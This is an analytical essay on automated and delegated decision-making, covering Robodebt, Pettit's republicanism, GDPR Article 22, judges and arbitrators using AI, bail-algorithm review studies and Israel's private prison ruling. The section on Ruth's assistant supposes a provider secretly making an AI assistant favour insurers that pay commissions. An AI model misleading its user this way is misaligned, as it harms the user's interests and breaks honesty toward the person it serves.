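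Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would overturn basic principles of administrative law if officials could disown a letter because it differed from what they had thought. He also suggested that the expectation of a human mental process was becoming "an artefact of the past", because agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare.

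The majority made a constitutive argument that an official letter is not a decision unless an official has made up his mind. That may be a good account of what deciding is, but it worked against Pintarich, whom it might have been expected to protect. He bore the consequences of a letter that the tax office had failed to read. If courts applied the same reasoning to fully automated systems, an agency could disown any output it regretted, and people might have no decision to appeal against. The majority did accept that their definition might not suit every legal question.

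Parliaments can avoid this problem by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024) identified 35 Australian federal Acts that let computers make decisions, and found that Parliament had passed most of the provisions with little or no debate. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which dates from 2001, the head of the department may use computer programs to make any decision she could make herself, and the law treats the program's decision as hers. This includes decisions that call for discretion, although a government advisory council recommended in 2004 that computers should make final decisions only where no discretion was involved.

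Deeming gives people something to appeal against and someone who is legally responsible. It also partly answers the authority argument, because Parliament has expressly permitted the delegation. But it does not make an unlawful decision lawful. Even if section 6A made every Robodebt notice the department head's own decision, she had no power to raise a debt on an average alone. She also could not explain to Daniel why he owed A$6,435 if she knew nothing about his case.

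### Pettit on freedom and control

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, reviving the ancient Roman idea that to be free is to have no master. Imagine a slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order. Pettit thinks this slave is not free, because he does what he likes only with the master's permission. The master dominates him simply by having a power to interfere that the slave does not control. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with what one does, the slave would be free for as long as the master's kindness lasted.

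He later argued for this view by extending a point made by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin:

1. A prisoner does not become free by losing the wish to leave his cell. So freedom requires that the options a person does not want are open too.
2. It would be just as odd to say that a prisoner had made himself free by flattering the guard into leaving the door unlocked.
3. So freedom also requires that nobody else can close the door whenever they like.

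Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, think they can explain the second step without accepting the third. The flatterer can leave his cell, but he cannot insult the guard and then leave, so he still lacks some combinations of options. They also argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so if there were no chance that the kind master would ever interfere, his slave would lose no freedom. Pettit replies that the slave would still depend on the master's goodwill.

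It is also possible to interfere with people without dominating them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and makes her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for it that evening, she refuses. She is interfering with him, but on terms he set and can change. Pettit thinks a state can similarly tax and punish its citizens without dominating them, provided they share equally in controlling what it does.

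Elections provide only part of this control, because a majority can elect a government that mistreats everyone else. Pettit compares citizens to editors as well as authors. They need to be able to challenge government actions in courts, tribunals and public debate, and those challenges must be able to change what the government does.

Pettit suggests two rough tests. Under the eyeball test, people are free in relation to one another if they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The tough luck test applies to the state. If a government decision goes against someone, she should be able to regard it as bad luck, with no reason to see it as the act of a will that people like her can't control. A decision to build a road beside a family's home might pass this test if the family had a fair hearing and the planners treated everyone's objections alike.

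Pettit's account allows elected politicians to delegate some decisions, and in "Depoliticizing Democracy" (2004) he argued that they should hand some to independent bodies. Politicians have an interest in where electoral boundaries go, and when they set criminal sentences, they are under pressure to respond to public outrage over a single crime. An independent commission may serve the public's considered interests better, as long as parliament can overrule or abolish it and citizens can challenge what it does.

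Pettit's theory therefore sets conditions on delegation rather than listing decisions that nobody may delegate. It still passes the equal-quality question, because uncontrolled power is objectionable even when its holder decides perfectly. The remedy is to give control to the people affected, which may or may not require taking the decision back from the delegate. Consent alone does not prevent domination. A worker may freely sign a contract that puts him at his employer's mercy, and Pettit would say that the employer then dominates him.

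### Did Robodebt's victims have any control?

On paper, Australians could contest a Robodebt notice by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, complaining to the Ombudsman or going to court. Some who appealed won, because tribunal members held that averaging their income could not prove a debt. The department then corrected those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and first-level rulings were not public, so other recipients could not rely on them. When a woman named Masterton brought a court case in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case.

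The appeals fell short of Pettit's standard because they gave control only to the few who used them, while the department kept its power over everybody else. The notices also failed the tough luck test. Daniel could not blame his debt on bad luck under fair rules, because senior officials had reason to know that the rules were unlawful and had avoided a ruling on them.

Pettit would say that the department, rather than the software, dominated people. On his account only agents, whether individuals or organisations, can dominate, and a program that divides annual income by 26 has no will of its own. Arendt objected to rule by nobody because citizens cannot find anyone who will answer for a decision. On Pettit's theory, even an official who is easy to find may be dominating people if they cannot make her change course.

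A better scheme would use each fortnight's actual pay, show recipients the calculation and let them correct it. When the tribunal found an error, the department would have to fix it in every similar case. Pettit would have no objection in principle to such a scheme sending notices that no official had looked at. But even if the original scheme had happened to produce only accurate debts, people who could neither understand nor effectively challenge them would still have been under the department's power.

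Some evidence suggests that the public cares about control as well as results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave British participants short descriptions of human or AI decision-making in tax, welfare and bail. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions said that the AI was hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The study measured how much control people feel they have, whereas Pettit is concerned with how much they actually have. On his account, someone who trusts a system she cannot challenge is still subject to its owner's power.

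The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. The audit body may matter most, because it could act without waiting for someone like Daniel to complain. None of this was law three years later. In July 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) listed a legal framework among the government's plans. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). An article on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill and is still consulting.

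### The European right to contest a decision

European law has had a right of this kind since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

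The word "solely" leaves a loophole in Article 22, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed the loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman's bank a score estimating how likely she was to repay a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision.

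The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bank that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA claimed to have decided nothing. In 2025 the court added, in an Austrian case about a €10-a-month phone contract, that customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

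*SCHUFA* and *Pintarich* concerned different laws, but they suggest opposite ways of defining a decision. The Australian judges looked for a person who had reached a conclusion and found none. The European judges asked what had determined the outcome for the customer, so a credit score could count as a decision even though nobody at SCHUFA had thought about her. If the definition is meant to let people contest the power others have over them, the European approach is better.

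In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change before it can become law.

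Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions and keeps tighter limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them contest them.

Pettit's theory gives no reason to object to these reforms merely because more decisions would start with a machine. But the reforms rely more on people complaining, and most people in Robodebt's pilots did not reply to the first letter. Article 22 also leaves a loan applicant in the position of the Australians who won at the tribunal, since she may get her own refusal reversed without changing how the lender treats anyone else.

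### An assistant that its provider can alter

Article 22 was written for organisations that make decisions about people, so it would probably do little for Ruth, whose AI assistant makes fifty choices a week on her behalf. The assistant has served her well for years, but the company that provides it can change its model overnight, rewrite its instructions or withdraw it. In Pettit's terms, the company resembles the kind master, because it has this power over her even if it never uses it against her.

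Ruth also gave the assistant its tasks willingly, but unlike the person who gave a friend the cupboard key, she did not set the terms on which the company may change the assistant. Suppose the company makes it favour insurers that pay a commission. Ruth would receive a sensible-looking recommendation each year without knowing that better policies existed. Pettit counts misleading someone about her options as interference, along with removing them or attaching penalties to them.

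The company could reply that it would lose customers if it behaved like this. Carter and Kramer would give that reply some weight, since the risk of losing customers makes interference less likely. For Pettit, a master who holds back only to protect his reputation is still a master. But he accepts that competition can reduce domination, because a worker who can easily find another job does not have to fear her employer. Ruth would be in a similar position if she could move the assistant's record of her life to a rival within an afternoon. If she cannot move the record and has forgotten how to manage without the assistant, competition gives her little protection.

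A more general objection is that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argued in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that any group strong enough to protect someone from domination could also band together to dominate her. A regulator that can stop the company from altering Ruth's assistant might also be able to alter it. This is a good reason to treat non-domination as a matter of degree. The maker of Ruth's calculator app also has some uncontrolled power over her, but the app affects very little of her life, and she could replace it in a minute.

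Some common proposals for controlling AI agents would not help Ruth much. Timcke (2025) suggests that users should be able to interrupt an agent at any time and that there may be value in making its actions reversible. These measures would help protect her against the assistant's mistakes, but she would not know to interrupt a recommendation that looked normal. To control the company's power, she would need notice of significant changes, the right to refuse them or leave with her data, and an independent check on whether companies were paying to have the assistant favour them.

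She could also run an open model on her own computer, where no company could alter it remotely. But if she needed her nephew to maintain it, he would have much the same power over her that the company had.

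## Judges and arbitrators: is a litigant owed a human decision?

Someone who receives a wrong debt notice can often challenge it before a court or tribunal. Pettit's theory explains why people need such a forum, but it does not obviously require a human judge. Many lawyers and philosophers think a litigant has a claim to a human judge even if a machine would give the same verdict, which is an owed-decision argument. Several courts and legislatures have begun to set rules on the subject.

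### Deciding first and asking ChatGPT afterwards

A Colombian mother living in extreme poverty asked the courts to stop her autistic son's health insurer from charging for his treatment and to make it pay for his transport. She won, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the ruling. He put questions to ChatGPT and copied its answers into his judgment.

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case partly to establish whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided it. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had chosen his position, identified the relevant rules and precedent, and resolved the case before he turned to ChatGPT. But it found that he had only partly explained his use of the tool.

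The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, set out the resulting rules in a guide. Judges may use AI to find precedents, manage files and correct drafts, but they may not let it replace their own reasoning when they interpret facts, weigh evidence, give reasons or reach a decision. They also may not ask a general-purpose chatbot how to resolve a case. A decision made by AI without a judge's assessment is invalid. The court based this partly on the right to a "natural judge", one whom the law has designated in advance, and interpreted that right as guaranteeing a human judge.

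The Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award despite a similar order of events. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had dismissed a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million against a health authority because the notice of the dispute came far too late. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he said that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the court found that every legal authority on which he had based his reasoning was fictitious, and concluded that he had delegated his authority to AI.

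If that is true, he also decided first and used AI afterwards. The fictitious citations prove that he didn't check them, but not that AI reached the conclusion for him, since a person can reach his own conclusion and then support it badly. The court argued more persuasively that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator who leaves the search for authorities to software has therefore skipped part of deciding. This also makes the Colombian test harder to apply, because a judge who has settled on a result but not yet tried to write reasons for it may not have finished deciding when he opens ChatGPT.

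The award may have been right. The Quebec Superior Court rejected the argument that the deadline was unlawful, and it had no power to annul an award merely for a legal error. It annulled this one largely because the parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten names and could expect him to decide the case himself. This is an authority argument, since an arbitrator's power comes from the parties. But the court also thought that a proper check of the sources might have changed his mind, so it did not have to decide whether a delegated award known to be correct would stand.

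A federal court in California avoided the question. LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked it to annul an award in favour of the video game company Valve, claiming that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) recounts that the award mentioned facts nobody had raised in the case, such as the supposed success of horror elements on Roblox, a children's game platform. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* adds the allegation that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT and wanted to finish before a trip.

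This evidence was thin, since people also add irrelevant facts and hurry before holidays. LaPaglia's side had even asked ChatGPT whether AI had written one of the paragraphs. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because it raised no question of federal law and the sum at stake did not exceed $75,000. She did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

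### What the statutes reserve for people

Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It also requires advance authorisation for AI systems in the courts.

The European Union's position is similar but less direct. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024), AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law and does not create duties by itself. The Act's binding text classifies AI that helps judges apply the law to facts as high-risk, so courts may use it if they meet requirements that include human oversight. The European Commission's example of such AI is a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies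 the relevant law and drafts the judgment.

So a judge could adopt a judgment that software had drafted in its entirety, as long as she made the final decision. Neither the Italian article nor the European recital settles how much of the work she must do for the decision to be hers. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that European law in general pays too little attention to the quality of human oversight.

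These rules combine two prohibitions. The first bars a judge from passing her case to anyone else, whether human or machine. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which the Quebec court quoted, forbid judges to delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program. The second prohibition applies only to machines. A state can replace a retiring judge with another person, but under the Colombian ruling it could not replace her with a machine. This prohibition needs its own justification, because a machine that held the office itself would not be deciding cases delegated by another judge.

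### When the parties want a machine

Some parties may prefer to have a machine decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer an AI arbitrator. Mayer Brown lists three safeguards for it: the parties must consent, the system handles only a defined range of disputes, and a human must review its work. JAMS, a competitor, has been more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that JAMS offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines only for disputes about AI systems.

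If the parties consent to a decision by software, the authority argument no longer applies. The argument that litigants are owed a human decision should not apply either if the claim to one belongs to them, because they can waive it. Two builders who disagree about the cost of a wall may toss a coin to settle it, so it is hard to see why they may not let software settle it.

French law is stricter. Mayer Brown explains that only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator in France, so a court might annul an award that software had really decided. The rule also excludes companies, which suggests its purpose is to make an identifiable person responsible.

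Consent is less convincing when one side writes the contract. Suppose an online shop's terms let software chosen by the shop decide all complaints. A customer who clicks "accept" has not thought about who should judge a dispute she doesn't expect to have. Mayer Brown recommends that parties discuss the use of AI early in each dispute, rather than when they draft the arbitration clause, because the technology changes quickly. By then, the parties would also know what they were giving up.

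The parties also cannot waive claims that belong to other people. Two parents might agree to let software decide where their daughter will live, but she has an interest in the decision too. In criminal cases, a defendant can give up his trial by pleading guilty, but a judge still has to sentence him. Victims and the public also have a stake in the sentence, so the defendant's preference for a machine would not be enough to justify using one.

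### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the fullest version of the argument that litigants are owed a human decision. She is concerned with grave decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a judge who sentences a defendant or a doctor who decides on a patient's treatment. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A judge owes the defendant "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent.
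2. When the decision is grave, showing this respect requires someone to bear its moral weight. She must endorse the judgment as her own, knowing what it will mean for this person's life.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Someone who merely reports its output does not do it either.
4. So a defendant whom a machine sentences does not get the respect he is owed, even if the sentence is correct.

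Susienka makes her objection intrinsic by assuming that human experts would agree with the machine. Her argument also differs from complaints about responsibility gaps, which usually begin with a mistake that nobody will answer for. She thinks somebody should take responsibility for correct decisions too.

Her second argument is that judges who have to apply a harsh law to particular defendants may come to doubt the law, and that their doubts keep the public debate about it going. If machines applied the law, fewer people would have reason to ask whether it was fair. This prediction is plausible, but it concerns the effects on society and would not give an individual defendant a grievance.

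The second premise is the most open to dispute. Susienka writes that someone who makes a life-changing decision about another person should feel something about it. But a defendant cannot see what a judge feels, and a judge who sentences people every week may need some detachment to do it fairly. The premise is more persuasive if it is about attention rather than emotion. A defendant can reasonably expect the judge to consider his circumstances, listen to his objections and take responsibility for the result.

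Her claim that AI cannot supply this attention is also only partly convincing. She goes too far when she objects that a machine would judge a defendant by statistics about other people, although probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A human judge who expects a man to miss court because he has missed it six times before is also relying on what people like him tend to do. Her argument seems stronger when she denies that current systems can take responsibility, because no company or court treats them as able to.

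### Huq's doubts and Tasioulas's reply

Susienka cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but his article of that name, published in 2020, mostly argues against one. Huq considered four possible reasons for such a right:

- **Accuracy:** people might decide better than machines. Whether they do depends on the task, so this cannot support a general right.
- **Participation and reasons:** people want a hearing and an explanation. But human institutions often provide neither, and designers can build some opportunity for both into an automated process.
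- **Individual treatment:** machines sort people into groups. Human officials generalise too, often less openly.
- **Effects on others:** automation might harm people beyond those it judges. This would justify regulating particular systems, but not giving everyone a human judge.

Huq concluded that people would usually be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk do what it predicts. Huq used the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and protection against discrimination.

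Huq is right to compare machines with the judges defendants would actually face, who can be tired, rather than with an ideal judge, as critics of machines often do. English and American juries also give no reasons for convicting someone, yet few people conclude that defendants are owed something better.

However, his list does not rule out Susienka's argument. He asks what human decisions provide that machines do not, and finds that machines could provide much of it. Susienka cares instead that a person with a particular relationship to the defendant takes responsibility for the outcome. A well-calibrated system does not replace that, just as an excellent nurse does not replace a daughter who ought to have visited her father.

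John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, argues for a right to a human decision in "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics" (2022). He says that how people reach a decision can matter apart from its result. In "The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law" (2023), he identifies explainability, answerability and reciprocity as features of a good legal process that a focus on outcomes misses. Reciprocity means, roughly, that the person judging is a fellow citizen who could be in the litigant's place.

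Reciprocity is harder for a machine to provide than explanation or accountability. Engineers might build a system that explains its rulings, and an official could answer for them, but nobody can imprison a machine under the law it applies. Yet Tasioulas does not think this proves that AI could never properly replace a judge. Someone waiting five years for a ruling on unpaid wages might sensibly accept less reciprocity to get a ruling this month.

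### Judges who barely look

If defendants are owed a judge who bears the weight of the decision, many who appear before human judges don't get one. In 2018 a federal appeals court described bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, that often lasted only seconds and where officials told defendants not to speak. It is hard to argue that these officials showed the defendants recognition respect.

Susienka can reply that people still have a duty even if they often fail to perform it. The defendants in Harris County could complain that their judges had ignored them, and the county could respond by giving them proper hearings. Because a machine has no duty to listen to defendants, it would not have failed in one by ignoring them.

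The reply works, but the argument now supports a defendant's claim to a judge who pays attention, and being human is at most one qualification for that. A human signature on a decision that nobody has considered does not satisfy this claim, so a country that gives its human judges forty seconds per case has not given defendants what Susienka thinks they are owed.

Susienka's argument also does not show that forty seconds of a person's time is better than careful assessment by a machine. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best available option, and that a person who has suffered from biased courts might want an AI judge. She would leave the limits on its use to public debate, although she thinks governments should first try to repair the courts. A sensible compromise would be to automate small claims that depend on documents, so that judges have half an hour for a hearing that could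 send someone to prison.

A judge can also take responsibility for a decision that software has recommended, if she considers the case and adopts the recommendation as her own. Susienka thinks this will rarely happen, because people are under pressure to agree with the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors could become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control.

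### Do human reviewers really decide?

In an experiment on judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Greiner and colleagues (2023) studied the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record to predict whether he will miss court or commit a new crime if released. Staff calculated the scores in every case, but the judge saw the scores and the resulting recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

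The researchers analysed 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge saw it and about 70% of the time when the judge did not. Counting agreements alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated the recommendation's influence. Seeing it raised agreement by only about five percentage points, though it may also have moved some decisions away from the recommendation, which would hide part of its effect.

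In a further analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the score improved decisions about cash bail. They treated a decision as mistaken if, for example, the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Automatically following the score, or a large language model that the researchers also tested, would have made them worse. Human review in Dane County was real and useful. But this was one county with a simple score, so the result is weak evidence of how judges would treat a well-written draft judgment from a newer model.

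Genuine human review can also make decisions worse. In "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Giving defendants a human decision will therefore mean that some are wrongly detained as a result, unless other judges can be taught what the better ones do.

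Recommendations can also change decisions without giving judges any new information. Kentucky recommended lenient bail to judges for some defendants but not others, which let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. She found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. She attributes this to the cover it gave judges, who could point out that they had followed official advice if a defendant they released committed a violent crime. This is close to the reverse of the crumple zone, because the judge keeps the power to decide while some of the blame shifts to the algorithm.

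The clearest example of nominal review comes from Polish job centres. From 2014 a computer program sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. It found that clerks had little time and feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. The program relied on a short questionnaire, so clerks who met the applicants would probably have disagreed with it more often if they had felt free to. The low override rate is therefore unlikely to mean that the program was nearly always right.

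By contrast, staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had information of their own. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that when a technical fault caused a risk tool to display wrong scores, the staff were less likely to follow them than correct ones, although they did not know about the fault.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which may have made them unusually wary, but the two earlier experiments gave the same result. A judge who signs whatever her clerk drafts is no more the author of the decision than one who signs whatever a model drafts,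 so a ban on machines alone would still let judges sign decisions they had not made themselves.

The studies suggest that review is more likely to be real when officials have time, have information the software lacks, and face no penalty for disagreeing. They also show that courts should not measure review by counting signatures or overrides. A court could copy Dane County and withhold the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases, then compare the results. It could also have judges record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, so that an appeal court could check whether they had followed the Colombian rule about deciding first. Some judges would probably write down the first thing that came to mind, so the court would also need to look at how often they changed their decisions and what reasons they gave.

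## Private prisons: the Israeli ruling of 2009 and acts only the state can do

In 2009, the Supreme Court of Israel struck down a law that would have let a company run a prison. The company would only have held people whom judges had already sentenced, but the court thought it still mattered who held them.

### The law and the challenge

In 2004 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, allowed a company to build and run a single prison near Beersheba for up to 800 inmates. The company would keep order, prevent escapes and look after the prisoners' health and rehabilitation. *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), the Supreme Court of Israel's judgment, lists the powers the company's staff would have. The company's governor could isolate a prisoner for up to 48 hours, order an examination of his naked body and approve the use of force to search him. In some circumstances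 the guards could use firearms to stop an escape.

The Knesset had taken precautions. Only the state prison service could try disciplinary charges or extend a prisoner's isolation, and state inspectors would monitor the company. The state would pay for all available places, whether or not they were filled, so that the company would not profit from keeping people in prison longer.

The human rights division of a law college, a retired senior prison officer and, later, a serving prisoner challenged the law. They argued that the company would probably treat prisoners worse than the state did, and that giving it power over them violated their rights however it treated them. In March 2009, months before the building was due to be ready, the court stopped the prison from opening. In November, eight of the nine judges struck down the whole law. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court prohibits privately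 run prison* quotes the chairman of one of the companies behind the project, who said they had spent 235 million shekels on it and were thinking of suing.

### Why equal treatment was not enough

Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, wrote the leading opinion. She thought it reasonable to fear that private prisons would treat inmates worse, but the fear concerned the future and the evidence from other countries was mixed, so she assumed that worse treatment had not been proved. She still found that a prisoner loses more liberty in a private prison, even if he serves the same term under exactly the same restrictions as in a state prison. This is the most direct ruling on the equal-quality question in this report.

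Her argument about liberty runs roughly as follows:

1. Imprisonment is justified only if it serves an essential public interest.
2. So it matters to the prisoner's right to liberty whether his jailer is acting mainly for the public or for itself.
3. A company that runs a prison for profit is acting mainly for itself.
4. So it violates his liberty in a further way, in addition to the imprisonment.

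Beinisch also found a violation of human dignity, because the company would be using prisoners as a means of making money. She added that an institution can express disrespect for people whatever its staff intend. In her view, Israeli society saw imprisonment as a task for the state, so handing prisoners to a business would be a sign to them that the state had given up part of its responsibility for them.

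The company replied that it was only helping the state carry out its decisions. Israeli law distinguishes such help from delegation mainly by how much discretion the helper has, and Beinisch thought a prison governor had a great deal. When a fight breaks out, someone has to decide at once whether to use force and whom to isolate, and inspectors can review the decision only afterwards. The governor's opinion could also affect whether a prisoner got early release. By contrast, the challengers accepted that companies could cook and do laundry, and the ruling left room for that.

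A violation of rights can be lawful in Israel if it is proportionate. The state expected to save 290 to 350 million shekels over almost 25 years and to improve conditions. Beinisch was willing to assume that it would, but thought the harm to prisoners' rights outweighed the benefit. If the state wanted better prisons, it could build them itself and pay the extra cost.

Beinisch's opinion objects both that the jailer seeks a profit and that the jailer is not the state. A charity that ran a prison at a loss would avoid the first objection but not the second. American courts also have difficulty separating these objections when they explain why legislatures may not give government power to private parties. Beinisch did not have to choose between them, because the company was both private and profit-seeking. She was inclined to think that Israel's constitutional laws reserve a "hard core" of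 powers to the government, including imprisonment, but she left that question for another case.

The objection to profit may also depend more on results than it first appears to. Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, discusses the view that the culture of profit-making organisations creates a risk of abuse. This is a prediction about private prisons, and he observes that the court relied on assumptions rather than evidence for it. Beinisch ruled out this reading of her main argument by saying that the violation would exist even if conditions were identical in public and private prisons. But some readers may find the ruling convincing because they are picturing a company that saves money on guards.

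### The dissent and the bottle of water

Justice Edmond Levy would have let the private prison open and judged it by what happened there. He described what Israel's public defenders found when they inspected state prisons in 2008. In one isolation wing, the cells had no toilet or basin, and staff gave prisoners a bottle of water a day, with another bottle and a bag to relieve themselves in.

Levy accepted that being locked up for someone else's profit adds to a prisoner's humiliation. But he thought a cleaner and less crowded prison might add more to prisoners' dignity than private management took away. He also pointed out that state officials have incentives of their own, such as promotion and pensions. In his view, the state had replaced direct control with supervision and could take the prison back if the company broke the agreed terms.

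Levy was asking what follows if the delegate does the job better. A large enough improvement may outweigh an objection that holds when the quality is equal. Beinisch's answer, that the state could provide decent cells itself, is right about what the state owes prisoners, but it is less help to a man who will spend the next three years on a mattress on the floor because the state has not done so.

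If that man had asked to move to the private prison, his request would probably have made little difference to Beinisch, who called the violation objective and said it did not depend on how prisoners felt. He might seem entitled to waive the right to dignity in return for a bed if the right is his, but she may have thought that the public also has an interest in how the state punishes people. If so, her argument is only partly about what the prisoner is owed.

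### Punishment in the state's name

The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel offer an argument that doesn't depend on profit. Dorfman and Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization*, claim that private parties cannot execute some government decisions at all, even if they do exactly what the state has ordered. Their argument about prisons can be set out like this:

1. Punishment is more than hardship. It condemns a crime on behalf of the community whose law the offender broke.
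2. Only someone acting in the state's name can condemn a crime on the community's behalf.
3. To act in the state's name, a person must defer to the public's judgement about what should be done, instead of following her own.
4. Such deference is possible only within a shared practice, in which politicians and officials continually work out what the state's judgement is.
5. A contractor stands outside that practice. It may conform to the state's orders, but what it does is not the state's act.
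6. So a contractor can lock an offender up, but cannot punish him.

This is a constitutive argument, about what makes an act the state's own. A shopkeeper who locks a thief in his cellar for as long as a court would have ordered has not punished him on the state's behalf, because nobody gave the shopkeeper that role. A company with a government contract is a harder case, which the third and fourth steps are meant to address. Suppose a new minister wants prisons to stop isolating inmates under 21. A prison governor employed by the state should comply even if she thinks the policy foolish. A company might reply that its contract allows isolation and ask for more money to stop.

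Dorfman and Harel's argument goes further than most objections to delegation, which allow a substitute to carry out a choice once the right person has made it. They hold that it also matters who carries out a criminal sentence. They apply the same reasoning to mercenaries, who in their view cannot fight for a country's public good even if they follow its orders.

I find the conclusion hard to accept as a claim about what punishment is. Suppose a man serves a ten-year sentence in a private prison in Tennessee. If this was not punishment, the state has yet to punish him, and it should at least be an open question whether it may now do so. But almost everyone would say he has served his sentence. Dorfman and Harel could answer that locking him up again would be a further wrong, because he has already lost ten years. The more natural explanation is that the state did punish him, perhaps in a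 way it should not have.

Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, add that privatisation cuts the link between citizens and the decisions made for them, which weakens their sense of shared responsibility. Researchers could test this, for instance by asking whether voters blame ministers less for a riot in a private prison than for one in a public prison.

### Who may settle a prisoner's rights

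The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli is more concerned with who decides than with who carries out the punishment. *The Wrong of Privatization* (2021), her chapter in a handbook that Dorfman and Harel edited, draws on Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that people without a state could not settle their rights against one another properly, because each would impose a private judgement on the rest. A state solves this by deciding in everyone's name. If it then gives a private body discretion over what citizens may do or receive, some people are again subject to the private judgement of others.

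This is an authority argument, so it counts against a company that decides which prisoners go into isolation, but not against one that only washes the sheets. It applies equally to a charity, because a charity's judgement is also private.

The Knesset had authorised the company by law, but Cordelli argues that a legislature's permission is not always enough, because a state that hands out this sort of power recreates the condition it exists to end. The argument resembles Locke's claim that a legislature may not make other legislators. It raises the same question of degree, since a governor's power to isolate a prisoner for two days is much smaller than the power to make laws.

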